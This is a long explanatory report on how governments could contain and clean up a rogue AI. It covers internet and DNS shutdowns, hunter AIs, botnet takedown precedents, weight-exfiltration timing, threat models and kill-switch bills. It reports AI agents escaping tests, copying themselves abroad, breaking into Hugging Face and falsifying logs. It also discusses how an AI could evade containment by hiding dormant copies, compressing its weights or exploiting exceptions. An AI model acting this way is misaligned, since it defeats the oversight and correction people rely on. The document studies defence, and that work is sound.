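The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbors which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbors pass these announcements on, so that routers everywhere can work out where to send data. A network that withdraws its announcements becomes unreachable. Facebook accidentally withdrew its own in October 2021, and its services were unavailable for about six hours.

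Shutting down the internet worldwide this way would require the largest networks (Tier 1 providers) to withdraw their route announcements at nearly the same time. Vermeer expects that this would make almost the whole internet unreachable. But the US government would have to control nearly all of these companies, most of which are probably based abroad. Other networks' monitoring systems might detect the change and automatically reverse it, and a capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks. If the government controlled only the American providers, it might be able to cut the United States off from the rest of the world, but this would help only if the AI was all on one side.

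The domain name system (DNS) looks like an easier target. It translates memorable names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, which have nearly 2,000 instances around the world. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

Even if all 12 shut down their servers, domain names would keep working for a while because other servers keep copies of the information. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. That would be a disaster for people but perhaps a minor nuisance for an AI, which can use the numerical addresses directly. A list of a million ordinary four-byte addresses takes up only 4 megabytes.

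Neither measure affects the cables. More than 99 percent of intercontinental traffic goes through undersea cables, and over 600 of these were in service or planned in early 2025. On land, networks connect to each other at more than 1,000 internet exchange points. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful. Thousands of people would have to pull out cables at hundreds of sites, after nearly every government had agreed. Explosives wouldn't work either, because there are too many exchanges to destroy without international cooperation, and satellites and private connections between large companies bypass the exchanges.

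### What a partial shutdown would achieve

Even a partial shutdown could disrupt much of the internet, because traffic is concentrated. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of it. Gruetzemacher, one of the paper's reviewers, also points out that a partial shutdown could disrupt an AI, although he thinks the AI would probably continue to spread.

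How much a slower connection would hinder an AI depends on what it has to send. If the connection between two of its sites slowed from 100 megabits per second to 1, sending a 1 TB model would take 93 days instead of 22 hours. A very large model divided between the sites could generate at most about four tokens a second across all its conversations, instead of about 380. But the 50 kilobytes of text files that define an OpenClaw-style agent would still arrive in under half a second, and so would orders to agents already running.

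A partial shutdown might therefore almost stop large models from crossing oceans but do little to stop agents from coordinating. It wouldn't slow copying within a single data center, or stop a copy that already has chips and power. Vermeer accepts that any internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would then have to organize its removal without the internet.

### Afghanistan and Iran

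National shutdowns are common. Governments imposed a record 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, according to Access Now's *Rising repression meets global resistance*. These were aimed at people rather than software, but they show how quickly a determined government can cut a country off and how much harm this does.

The Taliban cut Afghanistan's fiber-optic network at 5 p.m. on September 29, 2025. For 48 hours nobody in the country could use the internet, make a mobile phone call or send a text message, according to the UN's *Out of reach* (2025). IODA, an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech, found that responses to its test messages fell below 5 percent (*Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan*, 2025).

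The shutdown harmed people immediately. AFP's *Error 404* (2025) describes paralyzed banks, grounded planes and chaotic hospitals. The shutdown also delayed relief operations, according to CADE's *UN report examines effects of nationwide connectivity loss in Afghanistan*. Some residents of Herat and Kandahar traveled to border towns to pick up a signal from Iran or Pakistan. A global shutdown would do more harm, since this one lasted two days and affected one of the world's less digital economies.

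Iran's government was better prepared. International traffic passes through two main gateways, and the state controls all the major telecom operators in one way or another. During mass protests on January 8, 2026, traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC and had nearly ceased by 18:45, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). Even with this much control, the shutdown took more than two hours, and Palisade's agents needed only slightly longer to copy themselves from Canada to three more countries.

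The shutdown also came with some warning. Local disruptions began on December 29, and nearly five hours before the main cut, Iran's largest gateway started withdrawing the routes for a newer type of internet address that carries little of the country's traffic. An AI watching public routing data could have noticed those withdrawals.

About 98 percent of the routes for the main addresses remained in place. The government blocked traffic by filtering it at the edge of the network, and at first it also cut the domestic network and landlines. Even then, about 3 percent of addresses still answered test messages from Aceto and colleagues' sources, perhaps because some users had permission to stay online.

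Filtering can leave gaps, too. During the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran cut its international traffic by about 90 percent, but millions of people kept partial access through circumvention tools. In 2026, some stayed online through Starlink satellite terminals. The government tried to jam the terminals and sent security forces door to door to seize them. An AI that could break into well-defended companies would presumably find such gaps at least as well as ordinary Iranians did.

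The second shutdown of 2026 began on February 28, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes. According to Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, the shutdown lasted 87 days, with traffic well under 1 percent of earlier levels. On the first day of restoration, traffic reached only 40 percent of its peak for the year.

A long shutdown creates pressure for exceptions. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) found that traffic from approved users kept growing, first for officials and state media and later for selected businesses, while 90 million people had only a degraded domestic network. Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* reports that some approved users shared their connections until the government cracked down. According to RFE/RL, an official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day, or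 $70 million to $80 million including indirect losses. At that rate, direct losses alone come to about $3 billion over 87 days.

The same pressure would arise in an AI emergency. Hospitals, banks and power companies would have the best case for staying connected, and an AI with footholds in their networks, like the cyber firm's agent, could then stay connected too.

### Software that fights for computing power

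Vermeer's remaining option is to use other AI against the rogue AI, and he describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI on the machines it had reached and remove it.

Both would have to break into other people's computers and keep running there. In November 2025, Vermeer assumed this would be practical because the rogue AI would presumably already be able to do it. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. The break-in showed the skill a hunter would need and how hard it can be to keep such an agent under control.

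Digital vermin would not have to recognize the rogue AI, since they could take computing power from everything on a machine. Their main drawback is that they would also slow down other software on that machine, such as a hospital's. They would need to modify themselves fast enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to delete them. Vermeer would ideally give them a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first. They would not affect a dormant copy of the AI, which needs no processing power.

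People have already tried a crude version of a helpful worm. In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, which broke into Windows computers, deleted a harmful worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw that both worms used. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps. It did a lot of damage even though its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004 and it was far too simple to change its own programming.

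### An AI that hunts another AI

A hunter would do less damage if it worked, because it would attack the rogue AI and leave other software alone. The hunter would have to be able to defeat an opponent that adapts while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. A hunter with strict limits may lose to a rogue AI that can do whatever works. Hugging Face ran into a small version of this problem in July, when commercial models' safety filters blocked its requests for help analyzing the attack.

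If people loosened the limits and the hunter escaped their control, they would have two rogue AIs. The second would have started with official permission to break into computers, and perhaps a government's chips.

But a hunter could have a large advantage in computing power. The rogue AI might have to use whatever chips it could find on scattered machines, while its opponents could give the hunter whole data centers. OpenAI had around 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while $100 million a year would rent a rogue population only about 3,900 H100s at $2.95 an hour each. Vermeer thinks such an advantage might make up for the limits on the hunter. This is a good reason not to destroy data centers that people still control, even if the rogue AI came from one of them.

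Tools already in use are much more limited. OpenAI and Anthropic use AI to monitor agents on their own systems. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. None of these tools follows an agent onto someone else's computer.

Gruetzemacher doubts that a hunter would help much in the first hours of an emergency, because it would not immediately cut the AI off from data centers, networks or power. He thinks the hunter would be more useful for removing the AI after other measures have contained it.

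### Comparing the options

Only the internet measures have anything close to a precedent, and only on the scale of a single country. Much of this comparison therefore rests on judgment.

| Measure | Reach | Speed | Reversibility | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Wide, but global coverage takes hundreds of explosions | Damage is instant, with pauses of unknown length between explosions | People have to replace whatever it destroys | Possible loss of power, water and medical care, and a risk of nuclear war |
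| Shutdown through routing or DNS | Nearly global if the operators comply | Hours for routing, about a day for DNS | Fairly easy, if operators can still coordinate | Severe disruption of banks, hospitals and transport |
| Cutting cables and exchanges | Most traffic, but never all of it | Probably days or longer | Slow if people have cut or blown up the equipment | Similar, and longer |
| Digital vermin | Any machine they can break into | Unknown | Only if the kill switch works | Slow or failing computers everywhere |
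| Hunter/killer AI | Any machine it can break into | Unknown | Only if people keep control of it | The least if it works, potentially catastrophic if it escapes |

Vermeer considers the AI tools more likely to work, though he stresses that they are highly speculative. He suggests layering the measures, with AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to limit the rogue AI's spread, and the pulse only as a last resort.

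The order in which officials use these measures matters, because starting with the most drastic one might rule out better ones. A hunter AI needs the internet to reach the machines it is supposed to clean, so a shutdown would block it. An electromagnetic pulse could destroy the computers it runs on.

Part of the difficulty comes from requiring the United States to act alone and at once. If governments had planned beforehand, each could disconnect its own networks and data centers at an agreed signal, and none would have to seize a foreign telecom company or explain a missile launch. Vermeer thinks this coordinated local action could work better and do less damage.

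Governments could also have AI chips designed in advance to stop working without a valid authorization, as the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get around it. Countries would have to agree to build it into all cutting-edge chips, and the millions of chips already sold without it would keep working.

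## Finding and removing what is left

A power cut or an internet shutdown lasts only as long as people can tolerate it. When it ends, hospitals and banks reconnect, and so does any copy of the AI or any foothold that defenders missed. Gruetzemacher writes that lifting containment before neutralizing the AI "essentially resets the clock". A second attempt at containment might go worse, since a restarted AI could learn from what failed and the public might not accept another shutdown so soon.

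### What neutralization involves

Neutralization is easiest when nothing resists it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental losses of control, such as when automated systems interact too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately works against people. After an accident, it may be enough to turn off whatever let the systems coordinate. Machines could then restart in a safe mode, a restricted state for diagnosing faults, before resuming normal operation. He suggests that AI data centers might need a safe mode designed for this.

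An adversarial AI can prepare for the clean-up. It might leave dormant copies that restart once restrictions ease, and until then they would show very little activity that a search could detect. An AI that is contained but still running can also try to deceive or persuade the people removing it.

Never lifting containment would almost certainly work. Power might return, for instance, while networks and consumer devices stayed disconnected. Gruetzemacher expects that the AI would then probably keep quiet, and that people would be strongly tempted to reconnect. If they replaced the network and computing equipment first, they could be almost completely confident that the AI was gone. But he thinks they are unlikely to do this unless the damage is already close to existential.

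The cost of new hardware supports his view. Replacing only the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would take 2.5 million eight-GPU servers, which would cost about $1 trillion at $400,000 each. Phones and routers would add to that. The new machines would also need software and data restored from backups, some of which might date from when the AI was active.

Gruetzemacher wants each measure against an adversarial AI to stay in place until somebody verifies that the threat is gone, but his paper doesn't cover detection or verification. It therefore doesn't explain how fast a clean-up has to be, or how anyone would know it had worked.

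### A model of removal against spread

Biologists use a simple model to estimate whether a small population will die out, and it fits this problem fairly well. Suppose each running copy produces another at an average rate of b per day, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate of d per day. The next thing that happens to a lone copy is either its removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the creation of a second copy, with probability b/(b + d). In the latter case both copies, and all their descendants, have to die out. If q is the chance that everything descended from one copy eventually disappears, then

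q = d/(b + d) + b/(b + d) × q².

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b, and the smaller one is correct. If d is at least as large as b, all copies eventually disappear. If b is larger, the chance that all copies disappear is d/b when starting with one copy and (d/b)^N when starting with N copies.

If b = 0.10 and d = 0.08, each copy on average makes another every ten days and survives for 12.5 days. A single copy and its descendants have an 80 percent chance of dying out. If there are twenty copies at the start, the chance that they and their descendants all die out is about 1 percent. The table shows the same calculation for a slower and a faster clean-up.

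| Running copies at the start | d = 0.05 | d = 0.08 | d = 0.095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | about one in a million | 1% | 36% |

A clean-up that removes copies almost as fast as the AI makes them therefore works quite well against one copy but is nearly useless against twenty. Starting early helps more than working slightly faster.

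Even a clean-up that removes copies faster than the AI makes them can take a long time. If d rises to 0.12 and there are a thousand copies, the last one typically disappears after about nine months, which is longer than most countries could keep an internet shutdown going. At d = 0.20, it takes a little over two months.

Defenders can also reduce b. Barnett and colleagues suggest publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AIs, and strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and work platforms. In the example, halving b to 0.05 would make the copies' extinction certain even if nobody found them any faster.

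The formula assumes that each copy survives or disappears independently of the others. If twenty copies share a weakness, such as one stolen account that pays for all their servers, defenders may remove them all at once, and the chance of complete removal is far higher than 1 percent. The chance is lower than 1 percent if the copies warn or restart one another.

The formula also assumes constant rates. Defenders usually get better at recognizing copies, and the AI eventually runs short of machines it can use, so the true odds may be better than the calculated odds. They may be worse if the AI learns to hide, or if defenders remove the easy copies and then lose interest.

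The formula overestimates the chance of success if it leaves out dormant copies. If defenders remove every running copy, but five stored ones start up later at different times, and each has an 80 percent chance of dying out, there is only a 33 percent chance that all five do. A clean-up that looked complete would probably have failed.

### Botnets that outlived their control servers

Police and security companies have years of experience with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that an operator directs, usually through control servers. When police seize those servers, the malicious programs stay on the hijacked computers, much as anything an AI had left in other systems would stay there after a strike on its main facility.

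Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 new web addresses for instructions. A group of companies and researchers registered or blocked these addresses and directed many of them to a sinkhole, a server that records which machines contact it. The group made small errors twice in March 2009, which the attackers used to update some of the infected machines. The group otherwise mostly succeeded, and the attackers eventually abandoned Conficker.

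Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole's records to track infections afterward. Infections kept growing until about the end of 2010 because the worm could spread without orders. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In the median country, the number fell by 37 percent a year once the decline began. At that rate, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one.

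Several countries had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet without an operator wasn't worth the expense. The study is also a fair test of the constant-rate assumption. Asghari and colleagues rejected standard epidemic models partly because the models' rates were unlikely to stay constant for six years, but infections still fell by a nearly steady percentage.

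Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, hasn't clearly declined. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its makers or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that stopped the malicious program on the devices that received it. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025, within the range of earlier estimates for 2019 and 2022. It found no new versions or commands, so probably nobody is controlling the botnet.

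Half of Mozi's infections last less than about ten hours, so new infections must be replacing them just as fast as they are removed, which in the model means that b and d are nearly equal. The model predicts eventual extinction, but it doesn't allow for machines becoming available for infection again. A device that loses the infection but keeps the flaw can catch it again, and people also keep connecting old devices. At one Pakistani provider, the number of infected addresses that Mohammed and colleagues observed jumped from 4 to 1,014 in the autumn of 2025, perhaps for that reason. An AI's programs could also return after being removed if the flaws that let them in weren't fixed.

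### Emotet's return

The clean-up of Emotet was much more thorough. Emotet infected computers through spam email and then installed other criminals' software on them. Authorities from eight countries took control of its servers in January 2021, as Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced. The U.S. Department of Justice said about 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected since April 2020.

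Police replaced the Emotet file on the seized servers with one of their own, and infected machines downloaded it as a routine update. The new file cut them off from Emotet's operators. On April 25 it started uninstalling Emotet from roughly a million computers, according to SecurityWeek.

Emotet was back on November 14, less than ten months after the takedown. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on machines already infected with TrickBot. By the following March, Emotet had about 130,000 machines in 179 countries, according to Lumen's *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022), or about 8 percent of its former size.

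Emotet returned after the police had removed most of the installed copies, because its operators still had the code and could use someone else's access to computers. For an AI, the equivalents would be a stored copy of the weights, a person or agent willing to start it, and access to a system that the clean-up had missed.

### Two takedowns in 2026

On March 19, 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets that criminals rented to knock websites offline with floods of traffic. The botnets had hijacked more than three million devices in total, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

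The security company Bitsight was recording the attack orders sent to one of them, Aisuru. *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?*, its report, says the orders fell from 686 to zero overnight. In the week of March 24, as the operators tried to rebuild, Bitsight counted 123 new addresses for control servers. It saw attack orders again on April 15, 27 days after the seizure. They then averaged 521 a day, down from 1,559 before, and the botnet hadn't recovered by the summer.

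A new version of its sister botnet Kimwolf may be harder to stop. It finds its control servers without a domain name that police could seize, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. This version had been active since February, a month before the takedown, and it is unclear whether the same people made it.

The Sality botnet, which dated from 2003, had no central server to seize because its machines passed orders to one another. On August 31, 2026, the security company CrowdStrike, working with American and European authorities, fed the machines false lists of contacts until they lost touch with each other and with the operator. This cut off more than 15,000 machines, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. In Gruetzemacher's terms, this is containment, and the malicious program is still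 on those machines. Somebody still has to find and warn their owners, and the operator is at large.

### Where the comparison with an AI fails

Botnet programs are small enough to run on a router or a webcam. A 1 TB model takes much longer to send, and none of the home computers that Conficker infected could have run it, so it should spread more slowly than a worm. Defenders would have a few million servers to check rather than billions of devices, and the owner of a $400,000 server has more reason to look at what it is doing than the owner of a webcam.

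This advantage is smaller for smaller models. Kimwolf runs mostly on hijacked Android TV boxes, and Zhou and Freeman ran small models on devices of that kind. Agents that consist only of text files and use another company's model could spread as easily as any botnet program.

The more worrying difference is that an AI can adapt to the clean-up. Conficker's code stopped changing once its makers gave up on it. People partly rebuilt Emotet and Aisuru, but police can arrest people. A running copy of a capable AI could do the rebuilding itself, so seizing a central server wouldn't remove the decision-maker. In the model, b would rise and d would fall during the clean-up.

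Early 2026 models would probably have adapted badly, since they were poor at judging plans for evading monitoring in METR's test, but that result is now old. People would presumably try harder to remove a rogue AI than internet providers did to remove an abandoned worm, at least while the AI was doing visible harm. The hunter software that Vermeer describes would raise d if anyone could build it safely.

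### Evidence that nothing is left

Nobody can search every drive in the world, so defenders would have to settle for evidence that a surviving copy is unlikely. The best evidence would be that no copy ever left the data center. If complete records of outgoing traffic show less unexplained data than the weights would take up, no full copy went out over the network. But a 1 TB model can be compressed to 500 GB and still work fairly well, so 600 GB of unexplained traffic would not rule out a working copy. Defenders would also need the storage system's access records, in case somebody carried the weights out on a drive.

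Traffic records can't rule out the theft of a password or an agent's text files, because these are small enough to go unnoticed in ordinary traffic. Replacing all passwords and keys is safer than trying to work out which ones the AI took.

A sinkhole can help find programs that are still contacting a server for instructions, but its counts are rough. Asghari and colleagues explain that one machine can appear under many addresses. In Germany, for example, providers typically changed a customer's address every day. Firewalls hid other machines from the sinkhole. A sinkhole also misses any program that never makes contact, so detecting none doesn't prove that none are left.

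Defenders can also wait and watch. If they find running copies at a rate of 0.08 a day, the chance that a given copy goes unnoticed for t days is e^(−0.08t), which is 9 percent after 30 days and 0.8 percent after 60. Two months without a detection would be good evidence against a running copy, provided that the rate is right. OpenAI took four days to find the model version it had missed in July, even though it was on OpenAI's own systems. Months without a detection are hardly any evidence against a dormant copy, as Emotet showed by returning after more than nine months.

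It would make sense to reconnect in stages, starting with machines in a safe mode and watching each group before adding the next. If a copy starts running, defenders can then disconnect one group instead of the whole country. The AI might still wait until the last group was reconnected before acting.

### The records in the main facility

The Emotet operation depended on keeping the servers intact. Investigators got the addresses of the 1.6 million infected machines from them, according to Dark Reading's *Intl. Law Enforcement Operation Disrupts Emotet Botnet*. Dutch police also found a database of stolen usernames and passwords, and people could check whether theirs were in it. German police said they delayed the uninstalling until April because they could still collect evidence from the installed program, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.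 If police had destroyed the servers in January, they could have lost the list of victims, the database and the means of delivering the uninstaller.

An AI's main facility may hold similar records:

| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Outgoing network traffic | Whether the weights could have left, and where to look for them |
| Access to stored weights | Which people and programs read the file |
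| Accounts and payments | Which servers, workers and goods the AI paid for |
| Agents' activity and saved notes | Which outside systems they entered and what they left there |

Investigators could rebuild some of the facility's missing records from other sources. Network companies keep records of traffic, though often only samples and for a limited time. Banks keep records of payments, and victims may have logs of their own. But this takes much longer, and investigators also have to know whom to ask. They would have learned that from the missing records.

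A developer can avoid most of this loss by continuously sending copies of its logs to another site, under accounts that the AI can't use. This would also make the logs more trustworthy, since an agent that controls its own records can falsify them, as the cyber firm's agent did. The copying has to start before the emergency. If the only logs are destroyed with the building, defenders may not know whether they are looking for one copy of the AI or twenty. In the model, their chance of success is 80 percent with one copy and 1 percent with twenty. They would still have to decide when to turn the networks back on.

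## Threat models and emergency plans

Officials would have to choose their first measures before they knew how many copies of the AI existed. If they prepared for only one kind of rogue AI, they might cut power to a whole region to stop an AI that its developer could have switched off, or spend a week revoking accounts while the AI copied itself abroad.

### Four kinds of rogue AI

Gruetzemacher sorts deliberate losses of control along two dimensions. One is the AI's strategic capability. The other is its entrenchment, meaning how deeply it has embedded itself in critical infrastructure. Rating each as low or high gives four cases:

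- A weak and isolated AI resists shutdown or tries to preserve itself, and could do significant harm, but lacks the skill or access to be hard to contain.
- A capable AI that has just escaped operates independently but has no backup sites yet, so it still depends on computers and networks that people can identify.
- A swarm consists of many agents of modest ability, spread over cloud services and household devices. No single agent is sophisticated, but they copy themselves and are difficult to eradicate.
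- A capable, entrenched AI seeks power, has prepared for attempts to contain it, and may control money or physical assets.

He also defines three classes of response by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 covers local measures, up to disrupting a single data center. Class 1 covers larger restrictions on data centers, networks or robots, such as shutting down a whole cloud region. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. His definitions suggest the following pairings.

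| Case | Would destroying the main facility work? | Class of response |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and isolated | Yes, but switching the AI off would do the same | 0 |
| Capable, just escaped | Only if the AI has no working copy elsewhere yet | 0 for one known site, otherwise 1 |
| Swarm of modest agents | No, except against agents that use a model running there | 1, over a long period |
| Capable and entrenched | No, and it might hurt the defenders | 1, then 2 as a last resort |

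OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were closest to the first case, although they were good at hacking. Shutting them down stopped them, but two companies still had to clean up afterward.

Class 1 measures may not work well against a swarm. Gruetzemacher warns that they assume the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and agents running on other people's TV boxes don't. A Class 2 shutdown would reach them but would probably do far more harm than the swarm. The remaining option is a long clean-up, like those that police and security companies carry out against botnets.

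If an AI is already entrenched, destroying the main facility could leave it running elsewhere and deprive defenders of chips and records they need. Gruetzemacher reserves Class 2 for an AI that is about to disempower humanity.

The scheme has two weak points. A missile strike on one data center counts as Class 0, alongside closer monitoring, because it disrupts only one facility. That makes little sense if the data center is in a country with nuclear weapons. The grid also has no good place for the cyber firm's agent, which is entrenched because it has access to hospitals and utilities, but isolated because it may be unable to run anywhere except on its leased machines.

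### How long defenders have

In the second case, a few hours could decide whether destroying the main facility works. Suppose a closed model gets hold of its own weights, which take up 1 TB, and starts sending them to a rented server at 100 megabits per second. The transfer takes 22 hours, and getting the copy to run takes one more. To prevent a working copy, defenders have to cut the connection before the transfer finishes.

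Suppose they need a day to notice the transfer, five and a half hours to decide what to do, and half an hour to do it. (On July 19, OpenAI took about five and a half hours from the first alert to the first shutdowns.) The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change one or two of its assumptions.

| Situation | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Time to get out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
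| Starting case | 24 h | 5.5 h | 0.5 h | 30 h | 23 h | 7 hours late |
| Decision within half an hour | 24 h | 0.5 h | 0.5 h | 25 h | 23 h | 2 hours late |
| Detection in half the time | 12 h | 5.5 h | 0.5 h | 18 h | 23 h | 5 hours early |
| Detection in half the time, but the operator refuses and officials go to court | 12 h | 24 h | 2 h | 38 h | 23 h | 15 hours late |
| Starting case, with outgoing traffic capped at 10 megabits per second | 24 h | 5.5 h | 0.5 h | 30 h | 223 h | 8 days early |

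Saving an hour helps equally at any stage, but detection is where the most hours can be saved. In the starting case, even an instant decision would come too late, because the defenders have only 23 hours to act and 24 have passed before they decide. In the real incident in July, OpenAI took 12 days to connect its escaped agents with the Hugging Face break-in.

Deciding becomes the longest delay when the operator won't cooperate. It is also the easiest delay to shorten, because people can agree on the rules before an emergency. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system." OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity is one such policy.

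Connection speed matters more than any of this. At 10 gigabits per second, the weights would leave the data center in 13 minutes, before a person could read the alert and call a colleague. At that speed, only an automatic cutoff or a cap on outgoing traffic would help.

An air strike would do badly in this comparison because approving it would almost certainly take longer than unplugging a cable. A response that came seven hours late could still work, since there may still be only one copy on one rented server. But defenders would have to find that server, probably from the main facility's traffic records.

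### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The timing example assumes that people know what they are dealing with, but Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on an exercise in which the participants did not.

RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 places across the four runs, seven went to current or former senior US government officials, ten to current or former government staff, and 33 to analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, who advise the president in a crisis. The players needed no preparation.

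In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

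The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that preferably included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and keep the agents from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so wrongly blaming China for a rogue AI's attack might start a war with the country whose cooperation it needed most.

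Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They settled on strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating a data center fits on that list, and bombing one doesn't, because officials can reverse the isolation if they turn out to be wrong.

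By the second turn, players in every run wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then because the agents had spread so far.

RAND had written the worldwide spread into the scenario, so that pessimism isn't evidence about real AI agents. The disagreement over whom to blame is more informative because it came from the players, many of whom had government experience. Hugging Face faced a similar problem on a small scale in July 2026, when it knew that an AI system had attacked it but took days to learn whose system it was.

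### What governments and companies should prepare

The players also listed what they wished they'd had. Much of it was fairly ordinary:

- people who can analyze an unfamiliar AI model within hours, probably borrowed from AI companies;
- a way to communicate that doesn't depend on networks the AI may have compromised;
- a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, with instructions for taking it offline;
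- backups for finance, food and health care;
- a private channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI, set up before there is one.

They could not agree on what the public should do. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others expected vigilantes to smash equipment needed to end the crisis.

In 2025, RAND published a separate framework for preparing for and responding to a loss of control. Gruetzemacher says it emphasizes organizations' readiness and coordination among the many parties involved. The same year, the AI safety organization Apollo Research published a playbook, which he calls thorough and more specific. In it, Apollo grades incidents by how severe and how lasting they are, and asks companies and governments to limit the settings in which they use an AI, the resources it can reach and the actions it may take. For instance, an AI without permission to open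 outside connections should take longer to get out, which gives responders more time. Apollo also calls for emergency plans, testing before release and monitoring.

Gruetzemacher recommends building two kinds of switch. For accidents, he suggests circuit breakers that trip automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the AI disconnected.

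For an AI that is working against people, he wants a series of deliberate measures, each needing approval from a higher level than the last. He thinks circuit breakers would be politically easy to install now, but that these measures would be hard to prepare because they need the kind of authorization that governments use for national security.

The split is sensible, but responders may not know at first which kind of incident they are facing. Gruetzemacher's paper doesn't explain how to tell.

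### Laws and proposals as of December 2026

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a kill-switch bill on July 23 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-September and is not law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some companies that sell access to an AI system to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend accounts and shut the system down. It would apply if the system was built with more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

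The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident." That includes an AI interfering with a shutdown order, hiding its actions from monitoring, or getting unauthorized access to its own weights. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

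An order would go to the company and cover its own system. The bill gives the secretary no power over a utility, a server rented elsewhere or a stranger's computer, so the order would not reach a copy that had left the developer's control. It probably would not reach the cyber firm's agent either, because the mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from the system and the developer has no control over the machines the agent runs on.

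The bill has two more gaps that matter if an AI escapes quickly. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, but the AI in the timing example needs only 23 hours. The bill's definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing," and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. The bill says one kind of structured testing takes place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agents got out. It would be better to settle that question before an emergency.

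After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, which is the opposite of destroying the data center. This would keep the evidence, but it would also deliberately keep a dormant copy of the AI that somebody would have to guard.

Feldgoise and colleagues list two other bills, S. 5417 in the Senate and one from Representative Kean, among recent proposals to require kill switches. They note that some proposals would also let officials order the use of these switches.

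On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety. It revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a kill switch, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order did not require a kill switch but asked experts to consider the idea, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

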